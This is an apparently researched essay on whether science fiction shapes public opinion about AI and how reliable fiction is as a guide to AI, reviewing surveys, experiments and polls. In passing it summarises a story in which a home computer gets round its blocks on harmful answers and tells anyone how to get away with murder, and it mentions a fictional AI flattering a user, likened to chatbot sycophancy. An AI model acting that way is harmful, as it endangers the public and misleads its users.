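Someone who finds *Her* convincing may have concluded from the film that people could love an AI, or may find it convincing because they already thought so. Either way, they would give Nader and colleagues the same answers. Age and gender could also produce the pattern. Younger people and men were more open to a relationship with an AI, and if they were also more inclined to find films realistic, the two answers would go together even if neither had caused the other.

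Brewer and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by measuring viewing in March and changes in opinion afterwards. They also allowed for age, education, politics, religion and several other differences, but keen viewers may still differ from other people in ways that nobody measured. Six months is also a short time in which to detect the effects of repeated exposure. If someone who was forty in 2020 had been influenced by first seeing *The Terminator* at twelve, the analysis would have counted that influence as part of their starting opinion.

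Experiments avoid these problems by choosing at random who gets the story. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in age, taste and earlier viewing, so any clear difference between them afterwards must come from the story or from how the researchers presented it.

### "Killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons complain that the phrase uses films to frighten people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this complaint on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and describe the results on the website Good Authority. They varied whether the questions mentioned "killer robots". They also asked which popular science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons,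 and the other half answered it afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor an early reminder of the films had a significant effect on opposition to the weapons in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and the most dedicated viewers were even more opposed when they were asked about the films first.

The link between viewing and opposition is another correlation, because Young and Carpenter didn't decide who had watched what. They randomized the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction among dedicated viewers is better evidence that recalling films can affect an opinion. But that reaction comes from a small part of the sample, and it concerns weapons that decide whom to kill, which are much closer to the plot of *The Terminator* than the research funding that Brewer and colleagues asked about.

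When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral, philosophical and tactical objections. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike these weapons mostly because of what they are. That seems the simplest explanation, although a person could have first met a moral objection in a film and forgotten the source.

### What people learned from *The Hunger Games*

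Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, gave people dystopian fiction instead of reminding them of films they had already seen, as Young and Carpenter did. None of the fiction was about AI, but the three experiments show how brief exposure to a dystopian story can affect people.

Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a brutal government makes teenagers fight to the death on television, and then watched scenes from the film. Others answered the questions without reading or watching anything first. The participants were 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 people of college age, according to Jones and Paris's account in Good Authority. For the main question, they used a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always) to rate how justified various actions are against an unjust government.

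Across the three experiments, the average score for armed rebellion was 27 among people who had seen *The Hunger Games* and 20 among those who had seen nothing. The averages for violent protest were 27 and 21, while support for civil disobedience hardly differed, at 73 and 74. The story therefore made people more accepting of violence but not more supportive of protest in general, though most still scored violence well below the middle of the scale. People who already knew *The Hunger Games* reacted about as much as people who didn't.

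The researchers also tested whether any violent film would have the same effect. Car chases and fights from the *Fast and Furious* films produced no significant change. In the third experiment, one group saw real news reports about protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, with tear gas and bloody injuries. The reports also had little effect, and people who had seen *The Hunger Games* were more willing than the news group to justify violence. But the *Hunger Games* group in that experiment did not differ clearly from the group that saw nothing, which weakens the comparison. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which test for a change only in the predicted direction and make it easier to call a result significant.

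Jones and Paris found no evidence for the common expectation that dark stories make audiences cynical or passive. Trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it, and in the third experiment people felt no less able to affect politics. Cave and colleagues also found that 62 per cent of their British respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. If gloomy stories about AI affect audiences in the same way as *The Hunger Games*, they are probably not the main reason for this feeling.

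The participants seem to have taken a fairly specific lesson from the story, that it is acceptable to fight a cruel government, rather than a general feeling of gloom. A researcher studying how *The Terminator* affects its viewers should therefore ask whether they would let a computer control nuclear weapons, as well as whether they like AI. But Jones and Paris asked their questions straight after the clips, so their results don't show whether the change lasted a week.

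### Warnings without a story

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, as Bory and his co-authors fear "strong" narratives do. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

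The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people remained more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about extinction. So worrying about one danger doesn't seem to make people worry less about another.

A film might still distract people where a headline doesn't, because it occupies them for two hours and gives them characters to care about. But a headline is presented as true, and most viewers know that *The Terminator* is fiction. Anyone who thinks that films have a different effect needs evidence about films. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worry about, and that dramatic warnings could still affect which problems get money, expertise and regulation.

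Longer factual warnings can also change opinions quickly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned Americans before and after they read a packet of articles. Ninety-seven of them read a "Doomsday" packet, which compared the power of AI with that of nuclear weapons. There was overwhelming statistical evidence that they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society afterwards. They also had less faith in safety testing, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, which may explain part of the drop. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI.

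The other 718 participants read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of the versions used human-like language, such as describing how models "think", and the other half avoided it. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. Young and Carpenter had found much the same with the term "killer robots". People seem to respond more to a text's claims about AI than to its labels, at least after a single reading.

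### Experiments with invented AIs and imagined futures

Several recent experiments have used invented AI characters, though in very short stories. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes two in which participants read about what one workplace assistant did, where the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. The chatbot's conduct affected how participants judged AIs in general, so HAL could in principle make people think worse of other computers. But the stories were set in an ordinary workplace, and participants had no particular reason to find them far-fetched, as they might a film.

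Stories can also improve attitudes toward robots. In *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes*, a 2025 study, people read short descriptions and watched videos of human-like service robots. Their negative attitudes fell by 0.41 standard deviations, which the study counts as a medium effect, and they felt much closer to the robots. The material showed robots being considerate, so the result is not evidence about frightening ones, but it shows that fictional or staged robots can affect attitudes before people meet a real one.

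The most detailed recent evidence on imagined futures comes from two experiments with a program that helps people write stories about themselves. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants described their circumstances, and an AI system wrote the opening of a story in which a public problem affects their own life. They then continued the story, with suggestions from the AI. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. Other participants read a ready-made story on the same subject or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

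Writing about themselves made people feel that the problem was closer to their own lives than reading the ready-made story did. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, which means the average writer felt the problem was closer than roughly 64 per cent of readers did.

Changes in policy attitudes were much less consistent. On satellites, writers supported more protection than readers of the ready-made story by 0.54 standard deviations, and more than people who wrote about something else by 0.67. On science funding, the differences were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 difference could easily be chance. Nearly all of the change in attitudes toward science funding came from people who knew little about the subject. If stories about AI work the same way, *Her* could have changed more opinions in 2013 than it could now, when viewers can compare Samantha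 with a chatbot they use every day.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also looked at narrative transportation, and found that people who were more absorbed in their stories held more favourable attitudes to the policies. But absorption by itself explained almost none of the difference between writing a personal story and reading a ready-made one. Whether the problem felt relevant to the person's own life explained more of it. The researchers did not control these feelings directly, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

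Experiments on climate change have also found that a story can change how people feel without changing their views on policy. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, in some cases supposedly from their own child. Both kinds of letter increased the parents' concern for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

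*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports a more encouraging result from a British experiment in 2024. Participants got the same climate fiction story as a video, an audio recording or a text. Those who watched the video found it easier to imagine alternatives to the way things are now than those who read or heard the story, although they were no more absorbed in it. Films may therefore have effects that short texts don't, so the weak results from short texts may not apply to films.

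None of these experiments tests how a full-length film about hostile AI affects viewers' beliefs. Appel, Krause and colleagues did use a film, *Robot & Frank*, but its robot is a helper and they were mainly interested in whether fiction gives robots meaning. A more direct test would show a new film about hostile AI to a random half of a large group and an equally exciting film without AI to the rest, then ask both groups about real AI the next day and again after several months. A new film would be better than *The Terminator* because almost everyone would already know that film's plot.

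Researchers can also let people experience an imagined technology themselves instead of watching others do so. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating future technologies and recording how people behave in different versions of the future. They admit that the method has serious validity problems, since people may react differently to the real technology.

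### Why are so many people worried now?

By late 2026, concern about AI was widespread in the United States. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, included in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Decades of films about AI threatening human survival may have contributed to this concern.

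The timing makes it hard to believe that science fiction fully explains the rise in concern about AI. *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999. In the spring of 2020, when Americans had long known both films, 49 per cent of Nader and colleagues' respondents were optimistic about the future of AI and 20 per cent were pessimistic. The polls used different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but films that were already familiar can't by themselves explain a later rise in concern. As recently as October 2025, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits among 2,519 American adults, with trends similar to those in 2022.

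AI has changed much faster than films about it, and real events are an obvious rival explanation for changes in public belief. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports two rounds of tests by a firm that measures how people react to political messages. In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and it convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Before the second round, the full extent of a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public. The firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident and found this considerably more persuasive. People who had dismissed the danger as conjecture now had an actual case. The firm changed its script between rounds and other news may have mattered too, so this isn't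 a controlled experiment.

Personal experience can push opinion in the other direction. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had a random group of British working-age adults use generative AI. Afterwards, these adults viewed it more positively and did not feel their own jobs were at greater risk. Public opinion therefore reflects several influences, which a single figure for concern can't separate.

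Fiction may still affect how people understand bad news. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they showed people a message about AI with a picture. Support for AI was lowest among those who got a warning about uncontrollable technology with a picture of a menacing fictional AI such as Skynet, and highest among those who got a hopeful message with a friendly robot. British news outlets that illustrated articles about AI safety with the Terminator were giving their readers the same combination of a warning and a menacing picture.

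## Does fiction help people make sense of disorienting times?

A story about AI can help people understand what is going on without changing their opinions. Writers and scholars often make this claim when life is changing quickly. An essay in the magazine Noema about Ken Liu, an American author of speculative fiction, argues that new technology forces people to let go of comforting narratives, which is "existentially disorienting", and that art's role is to help people through it. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Science Fiction Becomes Real* (2026) recommends Walter Mosley's *Futureland*, a 2001 book of linked stories about a world run by technocrats and corporations, for its insights into coping with what lies ahead. The psychologist John Johnson goes further in Penn State's *Zombie movies prepared you for the pandemic*, calling stories "preparation for life".

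Other writers make more modest claims for fiction. At a panel on AI reported by PEN America (2026), the writer Vauhini Vara said there was power in admitting that nobody knows what will happen in five years, because people will decide it together. She thinks writers have always worked with uncertainty and that everyone else could now be comfortable with it too. Chiang told TIME that he didn't want to give science fiction any priority beyond being good art.

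"Making sense" can mean at least four things here, and each would need different evidence.

| What a story might do | Example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give people a concept of something new | A film shows what a robot carer might do all day. | People given the story describe the real thing more accurately than people given plain facts or nothing. |
| Arrange events into causes | Clarke's novel traces HAL's killings to an order that conflicts with its design. | People given the story explain real events better, or are better at predicting what comes next. |
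| Steady emotion | A zombie film lets viewers practise being frightened. | Distress falls further among people assigned the story than among others, and stays lower while the upheaval lasts. |
| Provide a shared reference | Residents who dislike police robots all know the same episode of *Black Mirror*. | Groups who know the story discuss the real question with fewer misunderstandings, or raise points that other groups miss. |

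One film can do several of these things. *Arrival*, for example, shows viewers an alien language and also makes them reorder its scenes to work out what caused what.

### When things stop fitting together

The meaning maintenance model, which the psychologists Steven Heine, Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs published in 2006, is a theory of why disorientation is unpleasant and how people respond to it. It defines meaning as a set of links that people rely on to know what to expect. Appel and colleagues explain that the links can connect things in the outside world, such as fire and heat, parts of the self, or the self and the world. In UC Santa Barbara's *Reading Kafka Improves Learning, Suggests UCSB Psychology Study*, Proulx imagines someone who puts a hand into a flame and finds it icy cold. The experience breaks a link, and people want to get rid of the discomfort this causes.

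People can respond in several ways when an experience contradicts what they believe. Suppose a woman believes that only people can offer comfort, and then a chatbot comforts her. She may decide that the comfort wasn't real and keep her belief, or she may change the belief. She may also leave the puzzle alone and become more committed to something else, such as her politics, since in the psychological model one source of meaning can stand in for another. Or she may start to look for new patterns in whatever is in front of her.

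A story could supply links that people lack, as a film might for a technology they have never encountered, or it could break links they already have. Appel and colleagues tested the first kind of story, while Proulx and Heine used the second kind to disorient people.

### A jewel thief and his robot

Appel and colleagues argued that new technology often arrives before people have any working idea of it, and that people may see no connection between it and their own lives. Science fiction might fill both gaps. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which three journalists go to interview the inventor of a time machine.

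The films were of similar length and had the same rating on IMDb. The students found them about equally absorbing, at 5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale, so a difference in absorption can't explain the results. The researchers had excluded six people who knew of one of the films. Of the remaining 56 students, 41 were women, and the average age was 21.

Straight after the film, and again online about 16 days later, the students rated a series of statements from 1 to 5. Some measured how clear an idea they had of robots that look after old people. Others measured how well such robots fitted their principles and sense of themselves, and a final set asked whether they would use one. These were the effects of seeing *Robot & Frank* instead of the control film:

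| Measure | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the idea | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Willingness to use a robot, overall | +0.16 (p = 0.54) | +0.12 (p = 0.65) |
| Willingness, by the indirect path | +0.30 (interval 0.07 to 0.70) | +0.32 (interval 0.08 to 0.76) |

A rise of a full point on a five-point scale is large for one film, and almost all of it remained two weeks later. Willingness to use a robot did not clearly rise. But with so few students, the uncertainty around the first willingness figure runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, so the film could have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

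The indirect path is a chain of three steps. The film raised clarity by 1.00. Students who scored one point higher on clarity scored 0.38 higher on how well robots fitted their sense of themselves, and students who scored one point higher on fit were 0.79 more willing to use a robot. Multiplying the steps gives the estimate:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

The researchers count this figure as significant because the interval around it doesn't include zero. But it is weaker evidence than the rise in clarity, because they randomized only the film. The other two steps are correlations between answers that students gave on the same questionnaire. A student who already liked robots might claim to understand them, approve of them and want one, even if understanding had no effect on approval or willingness. Some of the questions also nearly repeat each other. For example, reluctance to imagine robots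 supporting old people counted against fit, and being able to imagine using one in old age counted toward willingness.

The figures also suggest that the film put some people off. The indirect path contributes 0.30 and the film's direct effect another 0.03, but the total effect is only 0.16. If the statistical model is right, the remaining paths must add up to about −0.17. Appel and colleagues similarly suggest that people who understand a new technology better may find more in it to dislike.

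The students reported a feeling of understanding, but the researchers didn't check whether they were right. One statement was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", but the students weren't asked to name any. A screenwriter decided what Frank's robot could do, so students who took it as a guide to real products may have come away with a clear but wrong idea. A better test would have been to show them a list of tasks and ask which ones an existing care robot could perform.

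The experiment also doesn't show that they needed a story. The control film had nothing to do with robots, so a documentary or a brochure about robots might have worked just as well. Martina Mara and Markus Appel came closer to testing this in an earlier experiment, where people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet did. But that result is about unease, and a robot can seem less eerie to people who don't understand it any better.

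### A dentist in a snowstorm

Proulx and Heine gave 40 psychology students in Canada a story about a country dentist who sets out in a snowstorm to treat a boy with toothache. Half read a version adapted from Franz Kafka's "A Country Doctor", which becomes a series of non sequiturs and has bizarre pictures unrelated to the plot. The rest read a version that made sense. Everyone then copied out 45 strings of letters without being told that the order of the letters followed hidden rules. Finally, they looked at 60 new strings, half of which followed the same rules, and ticked the ones they thought did.

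On average, the Kafka readers ticked about 17 strings correctly and five wrongly. The others ticked 12 correctly and between four and five wrongly. So the readers of the senseless story were more inclined to see a pattern, and nearly all their extra ticks were correct.

The university's announcement began by suggesting that Kafka could make people smarter. People in the experiment found patterns in some letters, but none of them came to understand the story, or anything that had upset them, any better. A similar effect appeared without the story in a second experiment, in which 53 students wrote about times when they had been outgoing and times when they had been shy. Those who then had to argue that they had two different selves in one body did better with the letters than those who had to argue that they had only one.

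Proulx told UC Santa Barbara that the effect depends on surprise. People who expect something strange may still be disturbed by it, but they don't show the same improvement. That would exclude most people who choose to watch science fiction. He also doubted that reading Kafka before an exam would raise marks.

### Zombies before the virus

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to study fiction's effects during a real upheaval. In April 2020, Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 310 Americans for *Pandemic practice* (2020). They reasoned that a film about a disaster lets people see, safely and with little effort, how others might behave when institutions stop working, and that a frightening film also gives them practice in managing fear.

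The researchers grouped zombie, alien-invasion and apocalyptic films as "prepper" genres. Fans of these films said they were better prepared for the pandemic and reported less distress, such as anxiety and sleeplessness. Both associations were small. These fans did not score significantly higher on "positive resilience", the ability to keep having good experiences. Horror fans also coped better than other people. But people who were currently interested in pandemic films were no less distressed than people who weren't.

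These viewers chose their own films. People who are hard to frighten may watch more horror, and they would probably have been calmer in April 2020 anyway. Scrivner and colleagues allowed for age, sex, income and broad personality traits, but a ten-question personality test can't capture everything that makes someone calm. Johnson, one of the researchers, said the films "seemed to" help people. Scrivner was more careful in PsyPost's *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic*, saying the study doesn't show why horror fans were more resilient.

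Preparedness was also self-reported. Scrivner and others had recently launched a cross-cultural study of whether horror fans were following COVID-19 guidelines, such as social distancing and wearing masks. That would be a better measure of whether zombie films had taught them anything useful.

In 2020, many people sought out stories that resembled the news. *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, was among the year's ten most rented films, according to *Surfing uncertainty with screams*. People wanted such films, but an anxious person may want something that doesn't help. *What Media Helps, What Media Hurts*, a survey about coping with the pandemic, found that very stressed people used Netflix and television more. Stress can therefore lead people to watch more, so a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers might make a film look harmful even if it had helped its viewers.

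### Comfort from the arts

Research on the arts more broadly is encouraging, but little of it tests whether fiction makes events easier to understand. *The influence of arts engagement on the mental health* of isolated students in China describes earlier findings that reading, listening to music and making art during the pandemic were associated with less depression and anxiety. These activities most commonly helped by giving people a means of escape, which may well make them feel better but doesn't teach them about the virus.

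The same article, citing a team at University College London, reports that taking part in the arts improved people's ability to cope with their emotions in lockdown. *Predictors and Impact of Arts Engagement During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Mak, Fluharty and Fancourt, 2021), by the same team, examines this question using survey data from 19,384 British adults. Even a survey that large can't separate the effect of a hobby from the reasons people take it up.

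*Catharsis Through Cinema*, an Italian interview study of people who watched tragedies during the pandemic, concludes that films helped them step back from their own sorrows and gave them useful insights into what was happening. The study was small and had no comparison group. *Healing through art*, a review of similar research, accepted only studies of people who had turned to art to improve their well-being, so it is unlikely to include people who found art useless in lockdown.

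Randomized trials have tested creative bibliotherapy, in which a therapist or teacher uses stories or poems as treatment. *The impact of school-based creative bibliotherapy interventions* describes two reviews of this research. The first found eight trials with children, which together suggested a small to moderate improvement in behaviour. All the programmes resembled cognitive behavioural therapy to some extent, so the stories may not explain all of the improvement. The second review looked for sound studies of people with post-traumatic stress disorder, the condition closest to the aftermath of an upheaval, and found none.

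### A famous result that often fails

Some well-known evidence for the benefits of fiction has not held up well. In 2013, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a passage of literary fiction were better at telling what someone was feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Popular fiction and non-fiction had no such effect. The result suggested that a few pages of good writing could improve how well readers understand other people.

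Other researchers then tried to repeat Kidd and Castano's finding. *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero et al., 2016) describes a joint study by three research groups, which tested 792 people and found no improvement. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, part of an online record of repeated studies, lists six attempts. Four failed, one succeeded, and one by Kidd and Castano themselves had mixed results.

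Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, combined 70 experiments and found that reading fiction had a small average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, the average fiction reader would do better than about 56 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if fiction had no effect. The benefit was clear only for empathy and for understanding other people's mental states. The average benefit was also smaller when the comparison group read non-fiction than when it read nothing, so part of it may come from reading of any kind.

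People who have read a lot of fiction over their lives also tend to have better verbal and general cognitive abilities, but Wimmer and colleagues say the reading may not be the cause. Their results are about skills, and someone could be very good at reading faces and still be bewildered by a new technology. The failed replications are also a reason to be cautious about the experiments with *Robot & Frank* and Kafka, because both had fewer than 30 people per group.

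### Something to argue about

Stories may be most useful in helping people talk to each other. Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, argues that researchers in many fields use science fiction as common ground with the public. He cites a study in which the image of the Terminator got people interested in policy on autonomous weapons and seemed to keep the discussion on the real issues. The students interviewed in Budapest similarly used film titles as shorthand.

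But people who know the same story may interpret it differently. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, Dr Pulaski keeps questioning whether Data, an android officer, is a person. In *Justice for Dr. Pulaski*, the blogger ADH (2026) recalls being indignant on Data's behalf. After living with real AI products, ADH watches the scenes again and thinks Pulaski has a point. Two fans could use these scenes to start an argument about chatbots without explaining the background, but still take opposite sides.

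Researchers could test whether fiction improves discussion by showing some groups a film before they debate a question about AI and giving other groups a factual briefing of the same length. They could then count the misunderstandings and relevant points in each debate.

### Plots, dread and false comfort

Appel and colleagues point out that film plots usually follow from the characters' goals and tie up loose ends, so events seem inevitable in hindsight. This makes stories satisfying, but it may also make them misleading, because real events are often random. Someone who expects the world to work like a film may look for a villain or a plan behind an accident.

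The psychologists Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported in 2008 that people who felt they had lost control were more likely to see patterns that weren't there, even in visual static. Proulx and Heine's letter strings contained a real pattern, but there are many false ones in a confusing time, and a ready-made plot could be one of them.

ADH thinks, for example, that a novelist of the 1970s or 1990s imagining the 2020s would have had conservatives and older people distrust thinking machines, progressives defend the machines as an underclass, and mathematicians delight in AI's discoveries. In ADH's view, nearly everyone has taken the opposite side. This is one writer's impression, and ADH admits that the camps are not so neat, but a reader who relied on the old plots would have misjudged who was likely to object and why.

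Documentaries can have the same problem. In *The AI Doc* (2026), the co-director Daniel Roher is about to become a father and tries to deal with his anxiety about AI by interviewing experts. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) describes how he first talks to people who expect disaster. His wife then says she needs him to find hope, so he talks to enthusiasts. This sequence makes emotional sense, but Roher's need for hope isn't evidence about AI. Bender, a linguist who appears in the film, considers it a vehicle for hype.

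Stories can also make distress worse. *Recent developments in bibliotherapy for adolescent depression* describes research in which readers with eating disorders often reported that stories about the illness had made them significantly worse, while unrelated novels and memoirs generally did no harm or helped a little. If other fears work in the same way, a person who is already frightened of AI might do better with a detective novel than with *The Terminator*. This is a guess based on research into a very different problem, and Jones and Paris found no loss of political confidence after *The Hunger Games*. Still, reading about hard times doesn't cheer everyone up. Asked in Strange Horizons' *Critical Friends Episode 14* whether a climate novel had left her with a sense of optimism, the critic Octavia Cade answered, "Not so much, I'm afraid."

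False comfort is harder to detect because the person who has it feels fine. Wimmer and colleagues note that readers easily pick up incorrect information from fiction, even though they know writers don't always stick to the truth. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by David Rapp and others in which people answering questions about the real world relied less on information from a fantastic story than from an ordinary one, but still used it.

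### The best-supported kind of help

Of the four kinds of help, giving people a concept of something new has the strongest support, because the students who saw *Robot & Frank* were randomly chosen and still felt clearer two weeks later. This is evidence of greater confidence, but not of greater accuracy. Some evidence suggests that stories steady emotion, but it comes mostly from people who chose their own films and books, or from therapy in which a story was only one part. A shared reference is clearly useful as shorthand, though its value for discussion is largely untested. The claim that stories help people understand the causes of real events has the least support, and there is reason to doubt it because plots are tidier than real events.

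Appel and colleagues expected a film to make less difference to people who already know a technology well. Most people can now try a chatbot, so they have less need of a film to learn what one is like. They still have no experience of an AI that runs a government or escapes its developers' control. Stories could add most to people's understanding of such AIs, but people would also have the most trouble noticing if those stories were wrong.

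## How reliable is fiction as a guide to what AI will do?

Some old stories describe machines much like those people now use, though nobody can yet check a story about an AI that governs a country. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), homes have a "logic", a screen with keys that connects to a central store of information. People use it to make calls, check the weather and look up facts. One logic, Joe, leaves the factory slightly different from the others and gets round the blocks on harmful answers. Soon any logic will tell anyone who asks how to get away with murder. A repairman finally tracks Joe down and disconnects it. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the story among early fictional treatments of thinking machines.

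In "A Logic Named Joe", Leinster foresaw a question-answering machine in the home and the trouble it could cause if it answered everything. He was wrong about why a machine would do this, since Joe is the result of a manufacturing accident.

### One reader's scorecard

Yu, who ranked Chiang's novella about the digients first, set out the scoring openly. Yu listed fifteen features of the way AI actually developed, such as learning from human feedback, and gave each story up to five points for each. The features fall into three groups, which Yu scored out of ten and combined into a total out of 100. These are the top five works:

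| Work | How AI was made | What it could do | How people used it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
| Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
| Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

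The most surprising match is in Heinlein's novel. Mike, the computer that runs a colony on the Moon, can't reliably tell whether a joke is funny. Two human friends sort jokes from its collection into groups such as "funny once" so Mike can learn the rule from examples. Developers now train language models on people's ratings in a similar way. When the friends disagree, Mike tends to side with the newer one, and Yu suspects it may be telling her what she wants to hear, a fault also found in today's chatbots.

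Other writers anticipated artificial companions, such as Chiang's digients and Samantha in *Her*. Roald Dahl, Stanisław Lem and Greg Egan wrote about machines that produce literature. In *Aurora*, a computer that can run a starship struggles to summarise a journey, but improves because an engineer keeps criticising its drafts.

Stories were less accurate about how today's AI would be built. Yu found nothing from before 2017 that clearly describes the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A few works did involve learning from large amounts of human writing, such as Hertling's, in which an email program analyzes a huge record of messages to identify which words get the reply a sender wants. But the best-known fictional AIs, such as HAL and Skynet, are engineered rather than trained on human writing.

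Those famous machines are also good at nearly everything, whereas real ones have been oddly uneven. Bregman (2026) recalls in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that people laughed at ChatGPT in 2024 because it couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". Yu also found no story that predicted the order of events, in which chatbots reached a mass public first and agents were making mathematical discoveries within a few years. All five works in the table score zero for research discovery.

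### Remembering the hits

A list of successful predictions makes any genre look prophetic. Suppose writers published 1,000 stories about AI with ten guesses in each, and every guess had a one in twenty chance of coming true by luck. About 500 guesses would come true. An article could quote the best thirty, and people would forget the 9,500 that were wrong.

Yu's ranking avoids part of this problem because it shows low marks as well as high ones. But Yu began with what happened and then looked for it in famous stories, some of which may be famous because they now seem prescient. The lowest mark is zero, so a story that guesses wrong scores no worse than one that makes no guess. For instance, Heinlein's Mike becomes conscious when its components outnumber the neurons in a human brain, and Heinlein gains no points for that but loses none either. Liu's story came out in 2020, when companies were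 already training large language models, so he had less to foresee than Heinlein did.

The order also depends on how much each group of features counts. The published totals fit weights of about 40, 35 and 25 per cent. With equal weights, *Avogadro Corp* would move from fifth to second among these five. One reader's marks can show where stories came close, but not how often stories about AI turn out to be right. Measuring that would require drawing stories at random from each decade, listing their claims about AI before checking which came true, and counting every claim. It would also help to know whether engineers writing in the same years did any better.

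### Evidence from another planet

Even if fiction had a good record of predicting the future, its plots would still not be observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, named the mistake of treating them as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he raised the subject of advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. Few of them believed the films, and nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. But they would object that building a very clever AI had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical case.

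Yudkowsky once caught himself treating events in a novel as evidence about real technology. In a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, somebody pointed out that a character with such an interface in a Vernor Vinge novel didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the character nor the hardware existed, and that Vinge had just decided to write him that way. That decision might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected, if he was trying to forecast, but he might simply have needed a weaker character.

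Yudkowsky thinks fiction would be an unreliable guide even if its details were realistic, because storytellers can't write in probabilities. He parodies an attempt to do so, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45. A novelist has to pick one weapon and one future, even when the honest answer would be "I don't know".

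The story people start from determines which questions they ask. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which left out any future that had not been filmed. He measures the evidence needed to single out one future in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities, so ten bits pick out one possibility in 1,024. A future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* might take 100 bits. Somebody who starts by asking whether that future will happen has skipped almost all the work of deciding why it deserves attention ahead of countless others.

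The political scientist Drezner is more forgiving in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argues that experts and the public both turn to vivid fictional examples because history offers few examples of new technologies that threatened to end the world, and he is surprised that people don't do this more often. But few of the Americans in Brewer and colleagues' survey thought of science fiction first, so Yudkowsky's acquaintances may not have been typical.

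### Why films seldom end in extinction

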